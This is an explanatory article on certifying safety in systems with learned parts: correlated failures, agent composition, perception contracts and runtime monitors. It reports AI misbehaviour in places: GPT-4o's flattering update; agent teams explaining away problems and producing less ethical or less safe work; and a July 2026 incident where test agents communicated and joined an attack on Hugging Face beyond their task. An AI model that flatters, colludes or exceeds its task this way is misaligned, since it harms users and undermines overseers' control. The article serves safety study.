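Two detectors that share no fault, data or supplier can still have correlated failures if both find the same situations hard, such as detecting a person in dark clothes on a wet night. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each detector fails in 10% of these, independently of the other, and never fails in the rest. Each detector then fails in 0.1% of all situations, so multiplying the two rates predicts a joint failure in one situation in a million. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000, and the correlation between the failures is about 0.1.

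### Programs written by AI agents

Hiring several teams of programmers is expensive, which has confined N-version programming to a few specialised uses. Coding agents make extra versions cheap, so researchers are again testing whether versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with 23 language models writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

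Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake in geometry. The specification required each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them and can be far larger when the points are almost in a line. Programs written by different agents and in different languages made this mistake. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

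Voting still reduced failures: across every group of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. They consider this strong support for N-version programming with agents. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting works well against one bad version's unusual errors but cannot remove an error that two of the three share.

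A larger study was less favourable to independence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of pairs of faulty solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8%.

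The study also measured how much voting improved reliability. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, less than half the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the expected gain. Using different models helped far more than using different programming languages or prompts. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

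The researchers then read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. Programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, which showed up differently depending on the input. This is discouraging for a safety case, because two components can look independent on a test set and still share a weakness that other inputs would reveal.

Both experiments concern model-written programs, which are ordinary code. They show that models can be a shared source of faults, but they don't measure how two perception models fail on a road. The contest study also left out the largest models of its time.

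### Do language models make the same mistakes?

There is more direct evidence for systems whose components are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed published answers to multiple-choice questions from two collections, one with 71 models and the other with 349. Across all pairs of models in the first collection, when both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In the second collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

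Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. A manufacturer that buys from two suppliers for diversity might not find out that both built on the same model.

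This measures how similar two models' errors are when both fail. It does not measure how often they fail together, so it differs from the ρ in the formula above. It matters for systems that compare answers and treat disagreement as a warning, because two identical wrong answers trigger no warning. Two pedestrian detectors that both miss someone always agree, so for them failing together is the same as making the same error.

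It remains unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings could be right. Stronger models might fail together less often but pick the same wrong answer when they do. Neither result supports assuming that the correlation will fall to 0.0001 as models improve.

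### Do different sensors solve the problem?

Mobileye's defenders can fairly object that none of these experiments used a camera and a radar. Two networks given the same picture have the same information, so both will fail if a pedestrian is invisible in it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case on physics. Radar works well in bad weather but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has trouble with bad weather but not with metal. Although fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, the researchers argue that the effects differ, because the camera misses objects while lidar detects objects that aren't there when its pulses reflect off particles in the air. They add that when a subsystem detects bad conditions, it will slow the car, which makes mistakes less dangerous.

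This is a good reason to expect a lower correlation than between two camera networks, and the drop from about 0.6 to 0.24 in the digit experiments is consistent with that, though those experiments used only toy data. But it doesn't justify expecting 0.0001, because fog also weakens lidar pulses on their way to a distant object, so lidar can miss things in fog too. Using different sensors also doesn't remove gaps that the two training sets may share, such as having no examples of a person lying in the road. The channels may also share labelling rules, a map or a test set.

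The argument from physics supports only a qualitative claim, but the calculation requires a number. Engineers can list the known causes of failure and check that none of them affects both channels. This leaves out the causes nobody has thought of, which could easily account for most failures when the failure rate is as low as one in 10⁸ hours.

Redundancy is still worth having when failures are correlated. At a correlation of 0.24, adding a second channel prevents about three-quarters of one channel's failures, so a carmaker that left it out because independence was unproven would make the car more dangerous. Gottschalk and colleagues agree that redundancy could moderately reduce the amount of testing. Engineers can also account for correlation when they set each channel's failure target. If they can show that the correlation ρ is at most 0.01, and the system's target is 10⁻⁸ failures per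 hour, each channel may fail at most about once in 10⁶ hours. That is a hundred times stricter than the target under independence, but a hundred times less strict than the target for a system with only one channel.

Redundancy cannot justify the full reduction from 10⁹ to 10⁵ hours if the components' failures are correlated. Mobileye no longer bases its safety argument on failure rates alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) write that a long average time between failures is critical but not sufficient, and that a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about how it defines them.

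### When one channel changes

Suppose a carmaker has shown that its camera and lidar channels each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 10⁸ hours. It then retrains the camera model, and tests of the camera channel alone show half as many failures as before. The joint failure rate could now be anything from zero to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, because the retrained camera channel might never fail at the same time as the lidar, or might fail only when the lidar does.

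If the developers trained the new camera model on the lidar model's labels, as in the example in the first section, 1% of its remaining failures might coincide with lidar failures. The two channels would then fail together once in two million hours. The camera channel would fail half as often and pass its own tests easily, but joint failures would be 50 times as common.

Counting negative flips gives an upper limit. A new joint failure can only occur where the new camera model fails and the old one did not, so

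P(new camera and lidar fail) ≤ P(old camera and lidar fail) + P(new camera fails where the old one worked)

To keep the joint rate near 10⁻⁸, engineers would have to show that the last term is also around 10⁻⁸. This again takes hundreds of millions of hours, unless they know something about where the flips occur.

The correlation can also mislead engineers who approve updates. Suppose the camera and lidar channels fail together once in a million hours, and an update removes 90% of the camera's failures, all of them in cases that lidar already handled. Joint failures are as rare as before, but the correlation rises from about 0.01 to about 0.03 because the camera's remaining failures include all the shared ones. Engineers should therefore track the joint failure rate, and not reject an update just because the correlation went up.

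They do not have to repeat every hour of driving. As long as the lidar channel stays the same, they can keep recordings of its known failures and run each new camera model on them, provided the cameras were recording at the same time. This takes little effort and directly tests the cases where the camera channel matters most. It cannot provide more evidence than they had before, so an archive of ten lidar failures still leaves the 26% limit. Once the lidar model changes too, the archive loses much of its value, because the new model may fail in different cases.

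## Do agents and changes that are safe alone stay safe together?

Redundancy fails when two components fail at once, but a system can also cause harm when every component passes its own safety test and none of them fails. Researchers have recently studied this in AI *agents*, which are language models that act through software, for example by searching files, sending messages or running programs.

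### Two safe agents, one forbidden result

Suppose a hospital uses two agents. One can read patient records but cannot communicate with anyone outside the hospital. The other can post on the hospital's public website but cannot open the records. Neither agent alone can publish a patient's record, but together they can.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a theorem about cases like this. The model consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules, where each rule lists capabilities that together produce another. The *closure* of a set, written cl, is everything it can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Let *u*₁ be reading records, *u*₂ be posting publicly, and *f* be publishing a record, which is forbidden. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Then

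cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

The first two sets are safe and their union is not. The theorem claims no more than that such a case exists.

Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. Such a graph cannot represent the hospital example. An arrow from *u*₁ to *f* would mean that the first agent can publish records by itself, but without any arrow to *f*, the pair would look safe. Two safe agents always form a safe team in this kind of graph, because anything the team can reach lies at the end of a chain of arrows from a single capability, and the agent with that capability could have reached it alone. Spera therefore uses a *hypergraph*, in which an arrow can start from several capabilities at once.

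Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about this effect for decades. Spera also examines 900 recorded tasks in which agents used several tools, and finds that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities together. This figure doesn't measure how often such combinations are dangerous, and most are probably harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

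### Agents that exchange messages

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related result in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They call an agent safe in isolation if it never asks to run a forbidden program when no other agent can send it messages. For every number *k*, they define a sender and a receiver. Sender *k* sends *k* to its partner and stops. Receiver *k* asks to run the forbidden program if it receives *k*, and otherwise stops. All these agents are safe in isolation, because senders never ask to run anything and a receiver on its own never receives a number.

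A regulator cannot make a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe if and only if both agents are on the list, however carefully it examines each agent. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both would have to be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they would have to be on it too. But the list would then include sender 1 and receiver 1, which are unsafe together.

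The proof rules out only a list that is right about every pair. A regulator could be stricter and approve only agents that never request a forbidden program, whatever messages they receive. This would exclude all the receivers, and no group of approved agents would request a forbidden program. But the regulator would also reject harmless pairs, such as sender 1 and receiver 2. Contracts are similar because they cover what neighbours may send. Testing an agent in isolation means assuming that its neighbours send nothing, which is false as soon as the agent joins a team, so condition 2 fails.

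Even the stricter list is not enough if the combined effect of several programs matters. Franco and Gershenson also prove that two agents can each run only permitted programs and still jointly compute what a forbidden program would. Somebody has to look at both agents' work to notice this, which is difficult if the agents belong to different companies.

### What the proofs leave open

Both papers prove that unsafe combinations exist, but neither proves that they are common. With 100 senders and 100 receivers, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs are unsafe.

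The proofs also do not rule out checking the whole team. In Spera's model this is quick, because engineers can pool the agents' capabilities and apply the rules. Franco and Gershenson show that engineers who can recognise forbidden programs can in principle check a group by simulation, if its memory, messages and running time are limited. But the number of combined states grows very fast as agents are added. If three agents each have 1,000 possible states, the group has a billion, and a language model has far more than 1,000.

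Restricting the architecture can help too. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe. If engineers show that a pool of 20 capabilities is safe, they don't need to check again when they divide it among any number of agents or later replace one agent with another that draws on the same pool. The hospital could keep the two capabilities in separate teams that cannot communicate.

This guarantee requires a complete list of rules, and nobody has one for a language model whose abilities change with each update. The formal model behind the guarantee also assumes that removing a capability never causes harm. This assumption is false for a team that includes a monitor, because removing the monitor can make a safe team unsafe.

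### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers face a similar problem when they approve several changes to one model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

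OpenAI's developers often test small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more prone to flattery.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main *reward signal*, which had been limiting flattery. Reward signals are the ratings that determine which kinds of answer training makes more likely. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 1 and each of three changes adds a competing signal with a weight of 0.2. Any one change reduces the main signal's share of the total weight from 100% to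 83%, but all three reduce it to 63%. If flattery becomes a problem below 70%, the changes would each pass a test alone but fail together.

OpenAI did test the combined model before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
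| Evaluation of flattery | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it. Within two days of the full release, something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The tests of the whole model missed the flattery too, so separate testing was not the only problem. OpenAI's specification for its models discouraged flattery, but no release test measured it. The harm also may not have required a combination of changes. OpenAI reported no results from retraining the model with one change left out, which would be the natural way to find out. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, so one change may have caused most of the harm.

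OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery before each release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

### Overlapping changes to Claude Code

A second developer's report is about quality, not safety, but gives more detail on how changes overlap. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, a trade-off that the company later reversed.

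Another change added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but according to Anthropic the instruction harmed coding "in combination with other prompt changes". Engineers found the harm by removing lines from the instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. This method measures a line's effect alongside all the others, so it does not show whether the line would have been harmless by itself. The evidence for an interaction is therefore incomplete.

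The remaining change contained a programming error. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The error lay where three parts of the system met, and it passed code reviews, unit tests and tests of the complete product. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning then hid the error in most sessions, which made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

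The three changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Someone who rechecks only the latest change may miss the cause, which could be an earlier one.

### One agent compared with a team

Researchers can measure interactions more directly by giving the same task to one agent and to a team that runs on the same model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones. Ten asked for consulting proposals, such as how a bank could earn more from loans, and two asked for software. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal gave those from single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out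 of 1, and those from teams 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but by the researchers' automated scoring this explained only about 22% of the gap.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for the consulting tasks and one software task but stayed the same for the other software task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found much larger gaps in newer models. The researchers asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set has 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so meeting the first goal means catching at least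 27 of them, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore have to choose between the goals. Each team had one manager and eight programmers.

| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. Better models do not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or of a team on a different task.

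The transcripts suggest that the main cause is *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in a team kept to their assigned parts, tested the finished program less often, and were more likely to ignore or explain away problems they found. Each agent may have followed its own instructions correctly, but none was assigned responsibility for the whole program.

Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably help. Teams reliably matched single agents only when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. The model was the same throughout, so changing how the team was organized was enough to close the gap. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found that teams did worse than single agents, so these results do not show how often teams do worse in general.

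### Why tests of one agent can mislead

An agent may behave differently in a group because the group puts it in situations that its individual test did not cover. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a name, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. Every group eventually settled on one name. With two of the four models tested, agents showed no significant preference among ten names on their first choice, but the groups settled on some names much more often than others.

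A simpler version with two names, Q and M, shows where the bias came from. After two failed rounds, agents with one history chose M 85% of the time. Agents with the same history but with Q and M swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. The bias was therefore present in each agent, but a test without any history could not detect it. The models are old, but the flaw in the test does not depend on them.

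Agents' individual accuracy sometimes predicts how the group will perform. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports a task in which a team succeeds only if every agent is right. With one model, agents in groups of ten were right 96% of the time, and all ten were right in 68.9% of runs, close to the 66.5% expected from multiplying their individual accuracies. But with Claude Opus 4.8, each agent's accuracy fell from 88.9% in groups of two to 14.7% in groups of ten. Multiplying the accuracies measured in pairs would therefore have greatly overestimated how often the larger group succeeds.

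Interaction can also undermine the independence that condition 4 requires. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compares agents working alone with the same agents discussing in groups. The groups ended with less variety of opinion in 98 of 108 runs, although the agents working alone also lost 44% of theirs. A developer who uses several models as judges should therefore collect their verdicts before the models read each other's.

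In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) found that the leading models passed at least 93% of tests in which one teammate pushed for something unsafe, but approved unsafe actions more often in larger teams where several teammates applied pressure. The paper also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, although they had recognised that the attack was outside their task. The evaluation organisation METR attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'", a trait that would be welcome in most tests of a single agent.

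### Safety of parts and safety of the whole

Systems safety engineers would expect such results. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it and the organisations that set their incentives. Like Rushby, they hold that interactions between parts can cause accidents even when no part has failed.

One of their examples is close to compositional certification. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

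The usual reply is that testing components still removes many faults, and Kroll and colleagues accept that good components are necessary. In the Drupal bug reports described earlier, only 160 of 3,392 faults came from interactions between modules. In Spera's model, an agent that is unsafe alone also makes every team that includes it unsafe, so individual tests can justify rejecting a team but not approving one.

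Engineers can also improve tests of individual agents by recreating the conditions of the group. Ashery and colleagues could expose the hidden bias by giving single agents mirror-image histories, and a regulator could expose receiver 1 by sending it the number 1. But the regulator would have to know which number to try, and a language model accepts any text, so nobody can test every possible message.

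## Which methods can give guarantees about a system with learned parts?

Engineers can't test every message a learned component might send, but they can sometimes work out which messages would be dangerous. If the rest of the system is ordinary software and well-understood physics, they can analyse it without the learned component and derive a contract stating what that component must do to keep the system safe. Nobody could write this contract by hand, so this method is the strongest case for certifying such systems part by part.

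### Leaving the network out

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues present a method that can give guarantees about a system with a learned part. They separate the controller and a model of how the vehicle moves from the camera and the neural network that interprets its pictures. They analyse the first part alone, allow the network to output anything, and find every sequence of outputs that could lead to an accident. The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption*. The system is safe if and only if the network satisfies this assumption.

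One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. In the coarsest version of the model, the position is left, centre or right, and the nose points left, straight or right, so the network has nine possible outputs. For each output, the controller steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead.

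Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight, but the network reports that it is on the left. The controller turns right. In the model, this puts the aircraft on the right and pointing right. If it then goes straight or turns right again, it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Only a left turn is safe, and only three of the nine outputs produce one: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The network can therefore get the position or the angle wrong, as long as the mistake doesn't change the command.

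Requiring a safe output is much more lenient than requiring an accurate one. Păsăreanu and colleagues model the network probabilistically and treat errors in position and angle as independent. With their published error rates, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network is fully correct only 31% of the time but gives one of the three safe outputs 74% of the time. The output is dangerous in the other 26% or so of cases.

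The researchers therefore also used the assumption as a monitor, which aborts the operation when the network's outputs violate it. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so they computed a stricter assumption that refers only to the network's outputs. They then confirmed, in a model of the complete system with error rates from 11,108 images, that the monitored aircraft never broke either safety requirement. Over a long enough run, the probability of at least one abort approaches 1, although it rises much more slowly with a more accurate network. With the monitor, the network's accuracy determines how often the aircraft stops but not whether it is safe. Accepting these stops to guarantee safety makes sense on a taxiway, where an aircraft, unlike a car in moving traffic, can usually stop safely.

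The monitor does not need the true position because the model of the aircraft is simple. Each command has exactly one result, so the starting point and the commands determine where the aircraft is. The monitor's seven internal states correspond to the seven combinations of position and angle that the model aircraft can reach. On a real taxiway, wind or a wet surface would make the result of a command uncertain. A more realistic model could allow several results for each command, but the monitor would then have to reject any output that might be dangerous in one of them, so it would stop the aircraft more often.

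With 101 position bands instead of three, the network had 303 possible outputs, the controller and aircraft model had 92,709 states, and computing the assumption took 82 seconds. Those 303 outputs are far fewer than the 10⁸⁰ possible object lists in the earlier driving example. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states can grow too fast to analyse, and suggest grouping outputs that have the same effect. They leave systems with several learned components, such as separate camera and lidar models, to future work.

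### Bounding how wrong perception may be

The weakest assumption doesn't depend on any particular network. Another approach is to take an existing network and check whether its errors are small enough, in each situation, for the controller to tolerate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) calls this requirement a *perception contract*.

Let *x* be the vehicle's true state and *h*(*x*, *e*) the estimate that perception produces in environment *e*, which includes light and weather. The controller *g* turns an estimate into a command, and *f* gives the next state. *R* is a set of safe states. A contract *M* assigns each true state a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates, and must satisfy two conditions:

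- Conformance: *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*), for every *x* in *R* and every permitted *e*.
- Correctness: *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is in *R*, for every *x* in *R* and every *y* in *M*(*x*).

If conformance and correctness both hold, a vehicle that starts in *R* never leaves it. Conformance ensures that the estimate is acceptable, so correctness keeps the next state in *R*. The same argument applies at every later step.

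For example, suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it back by half its estimated distance from the centre. If the car is *x* metres to the right of centre and the estimate is *y*, its next position is *x* − *y*/2. This stays within 1 metre if *y* lies between 2*x* − 2 and 2*x* + 2. When the car is in the centre of the lane, the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction. When the car is at the right-hand limit, the estimate can be up to 3 metres too far right but only 1 metre too far left. A single accuracy score would not capture this difference.

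Now suppose engineers replace the controller with one that corrects the full estimated distance at once. The next position is *x* − *y*, so the estimate must be within 1 metre of the true distance. In the centre of the lane, this controller tolerates only half as much error as the previous one. Engineers therefore have to derive a new contract whenever the controller changes, then check the old network against it.

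Automated tools can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and a model of the physics. Engineers can only test conformance, because no formula describes every picture a camera might take from a given position.

Astorga and colleagues tried this on a lane-following vehicle, using 24,144 simulated images. They divided the vehicle's positions and headings into 40 regions, and in their most successful setup found a contract for every region. On new images from 800 simulated drives, contracts with a slightly relaxed safety requirement correctly classified estimates as safe or unsafe over 99% of the time in regions where all the training images had been safe. In the other regions the figure was between 80% and 89%, depending on how they expressed the contract. They also found contracts for a farm robot that drives between rows of maize.

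The lane-following vehicle was not safe. When it was near the edge of the road and facing outwards, its network often failed and the controller drove it off the road. The contracts usefully identified where perception could not be trusted, but they did not certify the vehicle. The proofs also have a gap, because the researchers accepted a contract when the only counterexamples the solver could find were false ones caused by rounding errors. They acknowledge that this is not a proof.

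### Landing an aircraft with 92% conformance

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the idea to two larger systems in simulation. The first is an aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2.3 kilometres away, with six variables for its position, orientation and speed. The second is a racing drone with twelve variables, which ran the same perception software as the real drone.

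The program samples many states and lighting conditions and fits a contract that contains a chosen share of the network's estimates. It then calculates every path the aircraft could take if the estimates stayed within the contract. If some of those paths are unsafe, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and tries again. For the landing aircraft, this took 12 rounds. The remaining lighting conditions formed an irregular region because glare from a low sun hid the runway in some conditions but compensated for dim light in others.

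| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within the contract, in the sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract, in simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the approved conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The contracts were clearly good at distinguishing safe conditions from dangerous ones. But the proof assumes that every estimate stays within the contract. The 30 landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 410 were outside the contract, or around 14 per landing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these landings, although all 30 were safe, presumably because the controller recovers from isolated errors.

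To close this gap by testing, engineers would need far better conformance. If a landing involves 1,000 estimates and should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the contract, it is enough for each estimate to break it with probability at most 10⁻¹². Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three trillion test images with no violations. A proof that tolerated occasional violations would allow a less strict target.

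The table also shows how much conformance depends on the choice of test data. The same drone, network and contract scored 72.4% on the sampled states and 93.6% on states from flights. These flights happened to be easier than the samples, but a different route or airport could be harder. Li and colleagues state that their guarantee makes sense only if the conditions of use follow the same distribution as the samples.

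Later research has mostly improved the half of the argument that engineers can prove. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, show that a landing aircraft converges on its intended path as well as avoiding unsafe states. They used simulated images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, let the permitted error vary with the system's state, which gave tighter guarantees for a simulated car climbing a hill. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes how to check a given controller against the worst possible perception errors.

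*VISION-SLS* (2026) presents a method that plans a path and a controller together. The method kept a model race car safe in every test, compared with 93% of tests for an earlier method, but its guarantee holds only if the bound on perception error is valid. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses cases where that bound fails because the input from a camera or other sensor is unlike the training data.

According to the science magazine Nautilus, engineers are also using the approach to help land drones on aircraft carriers, and Boeing planned to test it on an experimental aircraft.

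### Monitors and backup controllers

If engineers can't establish in advance that a network will satisfy its contract, they can use a monitor to check whether it does during operation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends such monitors because preventing and removing faults before release is often not enough to certify a system that relies on learned perception.

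A perception contract is hard to use as a monitor because it starts from the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore inverts the contract. The method calculates the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If perception puts the car ahead at 30 metres and could be wrong by 5, the controller brakes as if the distance were 25. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had proposed a similar inversion that predicts the error in each estimate.

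Miao and colleagues tested their correction on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. It made 33 safe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to true states that fell outside the calculated set. They trained another neural network to calculate these sets, so the correction depends on a second learned component that engineers must also test.

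A more conservative design does not rely on the learned component for safety. A monitor tracks the vehicle and hands control to a simple backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stopped truck, and its backup controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 25 metres to stop. If the handover takes 0.4 seconds, the car covers another 8 metres, and the radar may be wrong by 1 metre. The monitor must therefore hand over when the measured distance falls to 34 metres, or slightly earlier if the learned planner could accelerate the car before the backup takes over.

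This calculation doesn't depend on how the planner works, so developers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof, as long as the monitor, radar, brakes and backup stay the same. They would still want to measure how often the backup takes over, because a planner that triggers emergency braking every few minutes is useless and may endanger the cars behind.

However, the backup protects only against hazards it can detect, and detecting a pedestrian may require a learned model too. A new planner could also take the car to places where the radar works less well. Backup control is therefore most convincing when a simple, trustworthy sensor can detect the danger.

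### Combining the confidence of several monitors

A proof about a complex system usually relies on several assumptions, which different monitors may track. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to combine the monitors' outputs. Engineers first prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. For each assumption, they then build and separately calibrate a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds. Finally, they combine these estimates into one probability that the proof applies.

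The simplest combination is to multiply. If one monitor gives 0.9 and the other 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the average calibration error of this product. If the two monitors' calibration errors are never more than *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their outputs have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the limit is

max(4*e*₁*e*₂, *s*₁*s*₂ + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₁*e*₂)

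With errors of at most 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the product could be wrong by about 0.14 on average. The proof requires the two assumptions to fail independently once the combined confidence is known, along with some milder conditions. The researchers warn that the result may not be conservative if both assumptions fail for the same reason. The limit covers only two monitors, and extending it to three or more is an open problem.

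They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In one, a weak car had to build up momentum to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. *AUC* measures how well a monitor separates safe runs from unsafe ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and how often the system was safe.

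| Monitor | Hill car, AUC | Hill car, calibration error | Underwater vehicle, AUC | Underwater vehicle, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial or current state | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model of motion and sensors | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

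Multiplying worked better than either monitor alone, and engineers can do it without data from both monitors running together. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method need that data, so engineers would probably have to collect it again after replacing a monitor.

The product's worst overconfidence was about 18 percentage points in both systems. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration removed it for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. A monitor this imprecise can give a useful early warning, but it can't support a claim about failures that happen once in a billion hours.

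### Adding up failure rates

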